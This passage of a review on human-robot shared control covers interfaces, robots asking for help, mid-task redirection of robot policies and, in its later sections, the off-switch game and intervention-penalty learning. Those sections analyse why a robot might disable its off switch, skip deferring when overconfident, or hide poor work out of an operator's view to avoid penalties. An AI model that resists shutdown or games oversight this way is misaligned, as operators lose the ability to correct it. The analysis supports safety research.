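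Some objects in the model both displayed information and accepted input. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one to tell the robot where it was. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and corrected the estimate by dragging the virtual hose back. A virtual arm showed each position before the robot moved, in green if the real arm could reach it and in red if it couldn't. Operators used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. The other 1% went directly to single joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs.

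The team learned most from trying to automate the grasp. They first recorded a successful sequence of actions and replayed it, but the replay failed repeatedly because nobody could check the grasp along the way. A second version played the sequence one step at a time and previewed each action, so the operator could see a mistake coming but could only abort. In the third version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used this version for about ten sequences per run, and half of the sequences ran without intervention. Operators paused an average of nine times per run to check and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 sequences failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

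The team won with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39. The winning robot still fell 12 times. The competition can't show how much of the lead came from the interface, because the teams also differed in their walking software and in many other ways. The three versions of the playback are better evidence because the robot and task stayed the same, but Johnson and colleagues give failure counts only for the last version.

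### A map in place of the video

Video can mislead an operator as well as leave things out. When a robot drives through a doorway, the door frame disappears from the picture long before the robot has passed it. If the robot then stops to avoid hitting the frame, the operator sees an open room and no reason for the stop. Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, suspected that people would understand the robot better if they saw the map it used to make decisions.

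In three experiments, novices drove a wheeled robot that was out of their sight. In "safe mode" the person drove, and the robot only slowed down or stopped before obstacles. In "shared mode", which is traded control in the terms used here, the robot drove itself and gave way for a while when the person moved the joystick.

| | People | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 visitors to a science fair, mean age 14 | Find up to five objects in 60 seconds | Robot driving or human driving | 2.87 or 2.35 objects found |
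| 2 | 64 museum visitors, mostly high school students | Explore as much of a maze as possible in three minutes | 3-D map or video, human driving | Similar area explored; 11.0 or 14.3 driving errors |
| 3 | 120 people in teams of six | Find three mannequins in the maze | Robot driving or human driving, both with the 3-D map | 467 or 641 seconds; 16.8 or 25.1 driving errors |

The software turned a flat map from the robot's laser scanner into a scene with raised walls, which the user could tilt and zoom. In the second experiment, everyone had a flat map. Half the participants also had the raised map, and the other half had video in the same window. An "error" was a vibration of the joystick, which happened only when the person pushed in a direction that the robot had already blocked. Fewer errors therefore suggest that people better understood why the robot would not move.

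People with the 3-D map also moved the joystick less, averaging 1,058 substantial movements compared with 1,229 with video. Bruemmer and colleagues treated this as a sign of lower workload, though a person can think hard without moving a joystick. The whole interface with the map used only 64,000 bits per second, compared with 3,000,000 for the video alone, so it can be used in bunkers and caves, where a video link often fails.

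The team never compared the map with video while the robot was in control. The human drove throughout the second experiment, so it doesn't show how well the map works for monitoring a robot that is driving. In the third experiment the robot drove in half the trials, but every driver had the 3-D map, so the results can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the robot's driving.

People can end up working against the robot when they can't tell who has control. In an earlier trial, the robot automatically started a routine to free itself when it got stuck. Users who didn't realize this kept steering, causing what Bruemmer and colleagues call a "fight for control". They changed the software so that the robot asked permission first. The third experiment produced the opposite problem, with some drivers refusing to turn when teammates told them to, saying it was better to let the robot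 choose the path.

### Does showing intent help people catch mistakes?

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) directly measured how soon a person notices that the robot is doing the wrong thing, which driving errors and finishing times don't measure. They gave a two-armed robot a head with eyes on a screen. In both conditions, the head and eyes turned towards whatever the robot was attending to, but in one, the pupils also showed a mirror image of that object, such as the plate on which the robot was about to put a bottle.

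Each of 33 participants told the robot to put an object on a plate and said "stop" if it made a mistake. They received no explanation of the robot's eyes. In each condition, the robot did the job correctly once, picked up the wrong object once and chose the wrong plate once.

| | Eyes only | Eyes with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the robot, wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Time to stop the robot, wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |
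| Rated understanding of the robot's processing | 3.42 | 4.90 |

The reflections helped people stop the robot only about a second earlier. They could have stopped it much sooner, because the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there, and a few participants did stop it around ten seconds earlier than usual. Most seemed to notice the wrong reflection but wait for the arm's movement to confirm it. Krüger and colleagues suggest that the eyes showed clearly what the robot was looking at but not why, since a robot may look at a plate merely to scan the table. A display of intent therefore has to distinguish looking at an object from being about to use it. People might also act on the signal sooner with practice, since each participant had only three trials with each version.

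*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested where to display the information. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Thirty people worked with a robot dog in a cluttered room set up as a disaster site. The robot searched for places that needed attention, and participants followed and did a small task at each one. Half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's position and the next 4.5 metres of its path over the real room. The other half saw the same information on a phone map.

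The researchers stopped everything three times, blanked the glasses and asked people about the robot and the room. The glasses improved people's perception of the robot. At the first stop, 13 of 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of 15 with phones. But the people with glasses were no better at saying what the robot was doing or where it would go next, even though its path was drawn on the floor in front of them. They were also no better at noticing hazards, such as a toy car crossing their way. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people who no longer had to look at a map gave that attention to the graphics instead of the room.

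Every participant in that study saw some display of the robot's intent, so the study compares two ways of showing intent but doesn't test whether showing it helps at all. A researcher also secretly drove the robot along a fixed route, which made the trials comparable but meant the robot never made a mistake for people to catch.

Displays can also prevent mistakes by the human. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), 41 people had to ask a robot for objects that it could see. Their requests were correct 66% of the time without help, and 95% of the time when virtual blocks at the work area marked the robot's field of view. Blocks close to the robot's eyes raised the figure only to 71%, so the same information helped much more when it was shown where people needed it. The blocks at the work area produced the most accurate requests, but people took 11.4 seconds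 on average with them, compared with 9.6 without help.

### What is the robot unsure about?

Confidence is harder to show than a path, because a single number such as "60% confident" doesn't tell the operator what the robot is unsure about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes doubt about which object an instruction means, whether an action will work, and whether the scene has really changed. These call for different responses. For example, the robot should ask if it is unsure which cup the operator meant, but look again if it is unsure whether its grip is firm.

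Newer monitoring methods could supply the missing detail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether and how the robot will fail while it is working. In one demonstration, the robot was told to put a mug on top of a shelf, and without intervention it left the mug on the table. With the probe running, the software paused the policy when the predicted risk passed a threshold and applied a remedy for that type of failure, and the robot succeeded. The software chose the remedy without a human, but an operator's screen could show the same kind of prediction, for example as "likely to miss the grasp".

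Prompting the robot's language model for a confidence estimate would be simpler but probably worse. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that language models' answers rarely indicate uncertainty unprompted, and that the confidence estimates they give when prompted are much too high. Experiments have linked this to people relying on the models too much and making more errors.

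### When the robot asks for help

A robot can show the human that it is unsure by asking a question, which also lets the human respond to the doubt. *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes a collaborative control system in which a mobile robot treats the human as a source of information, much like one of its own software modules. In one test, the robot stopped in front of a cardboard cat, which its sonar had registered as an obstacle. It sent the human a picture and asked, "Can I drive through?" The human said yes, and the robot drove on.

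Several modules may have questions at the same time, so a query manager chooses among them. Every question has a priority, an expiry time, and the levels of accuracy and expertise suited to answering it. The manager puts urgent questions first, discards expired ones, and uses a profile of the user to filter the rest.

| Question or user | Accuracy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I drive through?" | 50 | 50 |
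| "Stopped due to collision danger. Disable safeguards?" | 100 | 0 |
| "My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help?" | 0 | 0 |
| Novice | 30 | 30 |
| Scientist | 50 | 100 |
| Expert | 100 | 100 |

On these figures, only the expert is suited to answering a question about disabling the safeguards, but anyone can go and look at a stalled motor. The profiles also record how often each kind of user is available to answer questions. The profiles did not change during use, so the software still treated a novice who answered every question well as a novice.

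The robot can't count on an answer, so it must stay safe and keep trying to solve the problem while it waits. If nobody responds in time, it makes many of the decisions itself, but in other cases, such as a stalled motor, it can't continue without help.

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight people use the system for about an hour each. They used a handheld computer to drive a robot around a cluttered laboratory, and a small light on the computer blinked when the robot had a question. The researchers provoked extra questions with false sensor readings and a hidden emergency stop.

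Some people put off answering the robot's questions while they were busy steering, and others stopped what they were doing to answer. Some never noticed the light, and the question expired. A fluctuating battery voltage made the robot ask about low power repeatedly, until one user compared the questions to spam and started ignoring them. Another user, asked to set a safe temperature limit, chose a very high one "so I won't be bothered again", which made the robot less safe.

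One user thought the question "Can I drive through?" should give more detail about what the robot was about to drive through, even with a picture attached. Fong and colleagues thought that marking the obstacle or the planned route on the picture would help. Novices found that the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts tired of answering them but still found them useful for keeping track of the robot. The study did not measure performance, so it does not show whether the questions made the work faster or safer.

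Later research has taken up both difficulties. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) points out that a request for help may use terms or place names that the recipient doesn't know. In its tests, novices reported higher workload than people with more knowledge. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that sends each request to either a remote or an on-site operator, based on how well each has handled earlier failures. This increased the share of failures that the team resolved within the time allowed.

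### Does more information mean more work?

A robot in control is supposed to free the human's attention, but much of that benefit may disappear if the operator has to keep reading its goal, path, confidence and reasons. Researchers call this information *transparency*, and have mostly studied the problem with automated advice, such as software that recommends which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. One common scheme divides transparency into three levels: what the system intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that prediction is.

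The evidence supports the objection less than one might expect. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), people with more information judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in earlier experiments, decision times usually fell or stayed the same when people had more information. In *ReachVox* (2025), people reported less mental demand and effort when virtual reality showed them which places a robot arm could reach. A good display can save people from working out what the machine is about to do.

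It is less certain that the information improves results. Some of the earlier experiments in the same summary found no benefit, and in one, people became too ready to agree with the automation. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information helped only when it came with a recommendation. One ReachVox user also worried that feeling safer "could lead to carelessness". There are also few experiments. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched across safety-critical fields and ended up with 17.

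These findings carry over only partly to traded control. Timing matters more there, because a robot arm keeps moving while the operator reads, whereas a person who receives advice can usually read it before anything happens. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people what they would want from a robot that cleans a kitchen. The participants wanted short explanations when the robot did something surprising, giving the intention behind the action and the circumstances that led to it. "Going around the table because the floor is wet" would fit that description.

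Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that identifies surprising actions, so that the robot can report only those. That would save the operator's attention when a plan changes. It might not help when the robot has misunderstood its instruction from the beginning, because its actions would still match its plan. The operator can catch that mistake early only if the robot displays its goal before the arm moves. Correcting it without grabbing the joystick is possible only if the robot accepts a new goal.

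## How can the human change the robot's goal without taking back the controls?

An operator who sees the arm reaching for the wrong cup can say "the other one" without touching the joystick. The robot keeps lower-level control but works towards the new goal. Similarly, a driverless car keeps driving while a remote adviser suggests a way round an obstacle.

The human can make such a change at several layers of the software. A new goal goes to the planning layer, and a change in the order of steps goes to the sequencing layer. In the 3T software of Kortenkamp and colleagues, when the planner sends down a new plan, the sequencer ends or replaces the skills that are running. A correction to the robot's model of the world goes into its memory. A command to stop should bypass all of these layers. In each case the robot has to deal with its current movement, the object it is holding and the remaining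 steps.

| What the human changes | Movement under way | Object in the hand | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: "the sink, not the shelf" | Break off at the next safe point | Keep it if the new goal needs it, otherwise put it down safely | Discard it and plan again from the present scene |
| Steps: "skip the saucer" | Continue, unless it belongs to the cancelled step | Put it back if its step is gone | Keep the other steps, after checking that none relied on the cancelled one |
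| Constraint: "stay away from the vase" | Continue if it complies, otherwise change the path | Keep it, unless the constraint rules it out | Keep the goal, but check every later step |
| Belief: "that cup is dirty" | Pause if the movement relied on the mistake | Keep it or put it back, depending on the correction | Recalculate the steps that relied on the mistake |
| Stop | End it at once, or as soon as that is safe | Keep hold of it | Suspend it until the human says to go on |

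### Breaking off a movement safely

Some movements are dangerous to leave half finished. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives every step in a household robot's plan one of three labels. The robot may stop an "immediate" step at any time. It may stop a "safe point" step only at the next point the designers have marked as safe, and it must finish an "uninterruptible" step. Driving to the kitchen might be an immediate step, and pouring from a jug might be a safe point step, with a safe point once the jug is upright.

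CIRRA mainly fits new requests into a plan that is already running. It first checks that each action in the request matches one skill and one place. If not, it asks the user a question with a short list of options. It then splits the request into steps and looks for the next point in the plan when the robot will be in the right place. A language model checks whether a new step conflicts with what the robot will be doing there. If there is no conflict, the model chooses the best position for the step in the plan. For example, if the user asks the robot to rinse a glass while it is tidying the living room, it can do so during a kitchen visit that was already planned.

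The researchers wrote 120 test cases in which a request arrives partway through a task. CIRRA's decision agreed with the reference answer in 74.2% of them, 30 percentage points more than the best method that rewrote the remaining plan and 15 points more than the simpler method of using a language model directly. CIRRA also interrupted a real humanoid robot's skills at the right moment in every trial. But its rules keep every existing step in its original order, so a user who has changed their mind can't use a routine request to remove work from the plan, only to add it.

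In *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the robot's response to a changed instruction depends on whether its gripper is touching something. If it is, the policy reverses its recent movements, which returns the object to where it came from. If not, the policy goes straight to the starting position of the new task. For example, when a user asks for a lemon while the robot is holding a box of cookies, the robot puts the box back and then fetches the lemon. The researchers needed no new demonstrations for the reversal because they played ordinary ones backwards and paired them with instructions that didn't match.

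Reversing is a sensible default, but it doesn't suit every change. If a person told a robot carrying a cup to the shelf to take it to the sink instead, the robot would first put the cup back on the table. Reversing the arm's motion also can't undo some actions, such as pouring a glass of water.

### Correcting a robot in words

Spoken corrections are often too vague for the policy that moves the arm. "That's not trash" doesn't name a movement, and its meaning depends on what the robot is holding. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, from the company Physical Intelligence and two universities, therefore put a second model between the human and the policy:

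$$\hat{\ell}_t \sim p^{\text{hi}}(\hat{\ell}_t \mid I_t, \ell_t), \qquad A_t \sim p^{\text{lo}}(A_t \mid I_t, \hat{\ell}_t, q_t)$$

The high-level model takes the camera images $I_t$ and the human's words $\ell_t$ and produces a short command $\hat{\ell}_t$, such as "pick up one slice of bread". The low-level policy, a VLA named π0, takes that command, the images, and the robot's joint and gripper positions $q_t$, and produces a batch of movements $A_t$.

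The high-level model runs again every second and as soon as the user speaks, and it can also answer aloud. In one trial, the robot had picked up a bowl while clearing a table. When the user said "that's not trash", it put the bowl back down. After the robot carries out a correction such as "leave it alone", it relies on the user to signal that it may return to the earlier task.

People rarely interrupt robots in recorded demonstrations, so the researchers had to create examples. They cut recordings of teleoperated work into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each one. They then gave a large vision-language model the images and the label, and asked it to invent something a user might have said just before. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The high-level model learned from these pairs to choose a skill based on the user's words.

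The team tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. A person who didn't know which method was running scored how often the high-level command fitted both the request and the scene. Hi Robot's average was over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o often lost track once the robot touched something, and once gave the command "pick up bermuda triangle". π0 without a high-level model did not react to corrections.

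GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data, so this comparison mostly shows the value of that training. Two other tests show that both parts of Hi Robot's design contributed. Without the invented conversations, Hi Robot ignored remarks such as "this is not trash". With them but without a separate high-level model, the policy often went back to clearing everything off the table. When a human expert typed the short commands, the arm made almost no mistakes, so most of Hi Robot's errors came from choosing the command rather than carrying it out.

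### A surgical robot that corrects itself

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar division for part of a gallbladder removal, in which the robot had to clip and cut two tubes. Its high-level model produces an instruction for the current step, an instruction for correcting a mistake, and a flag that selects one of the two. The low-level policy receives only the selected instruction. If the clip applier misses the tube, the flag switches from a step such as "place second clip on left tube" to a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me".

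The training data came from about 18,000 demonstrations on the gallbladders of 34 pigs. In some demonstrations, according to the project page for *SRT-H*, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then recovered. The robot completed the procedure on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had appeared in training.

Recovery matters because the procedure has 17 steps. A robot that completed each step 95% of the time and never recovered from a failure would finish only 42% of operations. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the high-level model was right 97% of the time about the next step, 95% about the flag and 70% about which correction to make. The system probably still succeeded every time because the model runs every three seconds, so it could soon choose again after picking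 the wrong correction. The robot took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon, and people still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the organs were outside the body, without bleeding or breathing. More importantly for redirection, the corrections in this test came from the high-level model, not from a surgeon. According to the project page, such systems should allow spoken guidance by humans. The design makes this possible, since a surgeon's words could replace the model's, but the success rate doesn't show how well the robot would follow spoken corrections from a surgeon.

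In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), the surgeon had a limited way to direct a policy operating on live rabbits, by pressing a key to select which phase of the operation it performed. The surgeon also placed the instruments and could take back control at any moment. The policy removed the appendix from three of four rabbits and was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds per animal. In the fourth rabbit, a separate safety controller stopped the arm before the policy's commands had affected any tissue.

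### When the robot ignores the new instruction

Hi Robot's low-level policy follows short commands well, but many other policies don't follow a new command that arrives partway through a task. Li and colleagues measured this in simulation with nine pairs of tasks. They changed the instruction before the robot touched the first object, while it was touching it, or after it had finished with it.

| Success rate | No change | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
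|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

To pass this strict test, the robot had to complete the second task and also exit the first task in the way the researchers had defined, for example by returning the object. SwitchVLA was trained to do exactly this, so the test favours it.

*DeRail* (2026) uses a looser measure that counts only whether the robot completes the new task, so a robot could pass after dropping the first object on the floor. Policies still did badly. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 90.0% of the time when the instruction changed after 10 steps and 34.4% when it changed after 25. On another set, its success rate fell from 23.3% for early changes to 0.8% for late ones. The researchers had deleted any movements the policy had already prepared under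 the old instruction, so leftover commands can't have caused the failures.

The more likely cause is that the policy gives more weight to the image than to the instruction. In the demonstrations that policies learn from, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so the policy tends to continue the grasp even when a new instruction mentions the stove. Even a policy that the researchers had trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving towards the object when they gave that instruction partway through a task. An operator therefore can't depend on the policy to obey a command to stop, and has to send the command to separate software or hardware that can halt the arm, such as the controller that intervened in the fourth rabbit.

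Other work supports this explanation. *HINT* (2026) describes language as a sparse signal, whereas camera images drive the movements continuously. It gets better results by marking the target in the robot's view. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies with altered instructions and scored them on the original task. Random sentences lowered success for all four, so the words do have some effect. But replacing the nouns made little difference to π0.5 on several sets of tasks, which suggests that it got most of what it needed from the scene.

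*ReSteer* (2026) uses a third measure, the share of states from which a policy can switch successfully to another task. Raising this share takes a lot of data because the number of possible switches grows with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs, each with many possible moments for the switch. ReSteer therefore collects data mainly for states in which the instruction has little influence on the policy's movements.

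### Pushing or retracing

The remedy in *DeRail* needs no extra training. The software runs the policy twice on the same picture, once with the new instruction and once with an instruction that is pulling it off course, often the old one. The difference between the two results shows which way the new instruction is trying to move the arm, and the software exaggerates it. In its simplest form, the command sent to the arm is

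$$a = a_{\text{new}} + w\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the robot would move 10 millimetres to the left under the old instruction and 8 to the left under the new one, because it still tends to move toward the first cup. The difference is 2 millimetres to the right. With $w = 0.6$, the arm moves 6.8 millimetres to the left instead of 8, and the software repeats the correction as the scene changes. In one simulated test of π0, this simple form raised the success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%. The full method, which weights each competing task by how close the gripper is to that task's usual path, reached 45.4%, but it requires recorded paths for all the candidate tasks. In 80 trials on a real arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, successes rose from 22 to 52.

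*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns the robot to a familiar position before it starts the new task. When a supervising model detects that the request has changed or that the robot misheard it, the robot opens its gripper and plays its own commands backwards until it reaches such a position. When the researchers gave a policy the corrected instruction after three batches of movements, without this retracing step, it completed the task in only 7% of episodes. With retracing, the system completed misheard and changed requests in 91% to 100% of episodes. The method adds delay, since each call to the supervising model takes about eight seconds and the robot holds still during the call. Opening the gripper would also drop whatever the robot was carrying, so the method suits light, unbreakable objects better than a full cup.

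Corrections that describe movement, such as "push right, slightly", are useful but cause a different difficulty. SRT-H can follow similar corrections because they were in its training data. But when RoboThink added them to the instruction of a policy that had never learned them, the policy's success rate under a random disturbance fell from 42% to 16%. RoboThink then trained the part of the policy that produces movements to read corrections separately from the task, and the success rate rose to 84%. A model generated these corrections, so it is not yet known whether people's less regular wording would work as well.

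### Would a robot have a reason to resist?

A policy that keeps reaching after the instruction "remain still" produces the movement that usually follows such an image, without choosing it for its outcome. But if a robot chooses actions by their expected value and delivering the cup is all that counts, its best plan could include preventing the human from switching it off, because it can't deliver the cup once it is off.

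*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this with a simple model. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action has a value of $U$ to the human, and being off has a value of 0. The robot tries to maximise value for the human, but only the human knows $U$.

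Suppose the robot is about to put a cup on the shelf. It estimates an 80% chance that the human wants this, which would be worth 10, and a 20% chance that the cup would knock over something valuable the robot can't see, which would be worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, if the human always decides correctly.

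The robot does best by waiting for the human's decision, even though its own estimate is that the action is probably right, because the human will stop the action if it would turn out badly and allow it if it would turn out well. For the robot, being switched off is evidence that the action would have done harm.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. If $p$ is the probability that the action is good, $g$ the gain and $l$ the loss, waiting is better than acting when

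$$(1-p)\,l\,(1-e) > p\,g\,e$$

The left side is the harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit that the human blocks by mistake.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, human never wrong | Value of waiting, human wrong 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 33% |
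| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | never |

The more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to defer to the human. At 100% confidence, it gains nothing from asking even a perfect human, and any chance that the human will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the switch. This is true even if the confidence is unjustified, which makes an overconfident robot dangerous. Calibration therefore matters here as well as in the robot's guesses about a mission.

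Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ is how sharply the human's willingness to let the robot proceed rises with the action's value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty is a reason to wait only to the extent that the human's choices depend on what is good for them. For example, the researchers say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a large red off switch.

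### How far does the result carry?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers match the robot's uncertainty to the real uncertainty rather than make it as high as possible. They show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies often makes poor choices about what to propose, and that the loss from these choices grows with the number of actions available.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error unrealistic in most cases. It works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine it. The central idea still holds, but the robot still prefers not to ask in some cases, so uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar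 conclusion with a human who sends signals about their preferences. It finds that uncertainty is necessary for deferring, because a robot without it will disable the switch if the human's reasoning is limited.

A harder objection is that the basic game lets the robot learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. In the cup example, it could look behind the cup with a second camera. The game also assumes that the switch works when the human presses it, although a real override can fail.

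The robot in the game has the same goal as the human but lacks information about what that goal is. Engineers would first have to build such a robot. The policies described above copy demonstrations and don't calculate the value of being switched off, so the game doesn't predict their behaviour. The game becomes more relevant once a robot learns from rewards over many attempts, because interruptions then affect what it learns.

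### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied such a robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They treated an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the robot's behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, certain learning methods can still find the best behaviour for their reward, as they would without interruptions, if the frequency of interruptions is limited.

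*Off-policy* methods can learn the value of one way of acting while the robot acts in another. Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a short route, for a reward of 10 on arrival, or a long one, for a reward of 8. The operator stops half of the trips on the short route and none on the long one, and a stopped trip earns nothing. A method that averages what happened values the short route at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, so the robot learns to take the long route. An off-policy method such as Q-learning values a half-finished trip by the best action available from there, which is to carry on and earn 10. The interruptions don't change that value, so the robot still prefers the short route.

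This removes one reason for the robot to avoid places where the human tends to intervene, but it also means the robot learns nothing from the interruption itself. If the operator stopped the arm because it was about to hit a vase, the robot will try the same route again unless its reward already penalizes hitting the vase. We can also conclude little from the result about a robot that can plan ahead and disable the switch, the case the off-switch game covers.

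### When an intervention counts as a penalty

Other researchers want the robot to learn as much as possible from interventions. Usually the robot copies what the human did after taking over, but the human may not be good at the task. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something was wrong but doesn't demonstrate how to drive. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the robot using when the human steps in. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, and it learns to make the total as high as possible. Because the learning method also accounts for later consequences, it discourages the earlier movements that led to the problem.

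The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot is doing badly. The researchers tested this with simulated supervisors of varying skill. A "good" supervisor intervened 95% of the time when its action was clearly better than the robot's, according to a separate estimate of long-term value, and 5% of the time otherwise. The table shows the scores for a simulated hand that had to turn a pen, where a reference expert scores 100.

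| Supervisor's own skill | Robot copies the corrections | RLIF, good interventions | RLIF, random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 73.5 | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| About 40% | 60.0 | 80.9 | 34.1 |
| About 10% | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |

With good interventions, the robot became much better than the two weaker supervisors and about as good as the strongest one. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

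We can tell that the penalty produced better work in these tests because the researchers measured the score separately from the number of interventions. But neither test contained errors that the supervisor couldn't see. In one, the peg was visibly in the hole or not, and in the other, the simulated supervisor judged every action by its long-term value. The random interventions tested a careless supervisor rather than one with a blocked view.

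A penalty for interventions rewards good work only where the human can tell good work from bad. Suppose the robot can put the cup down properly, knock it over, or leave it balanced on the far edge of the shelf, out of the camera's view. The operator intervenes in 90% of the cases where the cup tips over, never notices the cup on the edge, and interrupts 5% of the good placements by mistake. The average penalties are then −0.9 for knocking the cup over, −0.05 for placing it properly and 0 for leaving it on the edge, so the robot would learn to leave it on the edge.

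The theory behind RLIF has the same dependence. Luo and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one is at most

$$\min\{V^{*} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*} - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the policy the supervisor follows when acting, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy the supervisor uses to judge the robot. The last term grows with the supervisor's tolerance for small errors, $\delta$, and with how often the robot departs from the supervisor's choices, $\epsilon$. $\gamma$ sets how much later steps count. The supervisor can therefore act clumsily as long as they judge the robot well. In a further test, the results got worse as the researchers made the supervisor's judgement less accurate.

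The penalty could also give the robot a reason to prevent interventions. RLIF penalizes interventions, whereas the off-switch game treats them as information about what the human wants. A robot trained with RLIF that found a way to block the operator's controls would avoid the penalty entirely. The arm with the peg couldn't block them. For a robot that could, designers could put the controls out of its reach and check finished work separately, so that a low number of interventions doesn't count as success on its own.

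People also intervene for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance. If a user changes their mind, says "the milk, not the butter" and then grabs the joystick, RLIF penalises the robot even though it was doing what it had been told. Enough of these penalties could teach it to avoid fetching butter. Labelling changes of mind separately from corrections in the training record would prevent this, but the user would have to say why they intervened.

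## How do the motions pass from one controller to the other?

The robot is often moving or holding something when an operator takes control or gives it back. Suppose a robot hand is gripping a cup, and the operator takes over with a sensor glove that makes the robot's fingers copy the operator's. If the operator's hand is open at that moment, the robot's hand opens too and drops the cup.

A difference in pose is only one cause of sudden movements at a switch. A controller can also jolt the arm because it has accumulated errors from before the switch, and a robot can still carry out movements it planned before the human stepped in.

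A joystick avoids the difference in pose because it commands a speed, which is zero until someone pushes it. Some researchers still prefer devices that copy a pose, and Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*. With a phone or a space mouse (a knob that the operator pushes and twists), every input is a change from the robot's current position. The operator has no fixed reference for where the robot is, and the recorded movements are jerkier and harder for a policy to learn.

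### The stored error

Control engineers call a switch without a jolt *bumpless transfer*. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) defines it as avoiding jumps in the control signal when someone turns a controller on, replaces it or changes its settings.

The jolt comes from the way common controllers work. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the standard formula, which without its optional third term is

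$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

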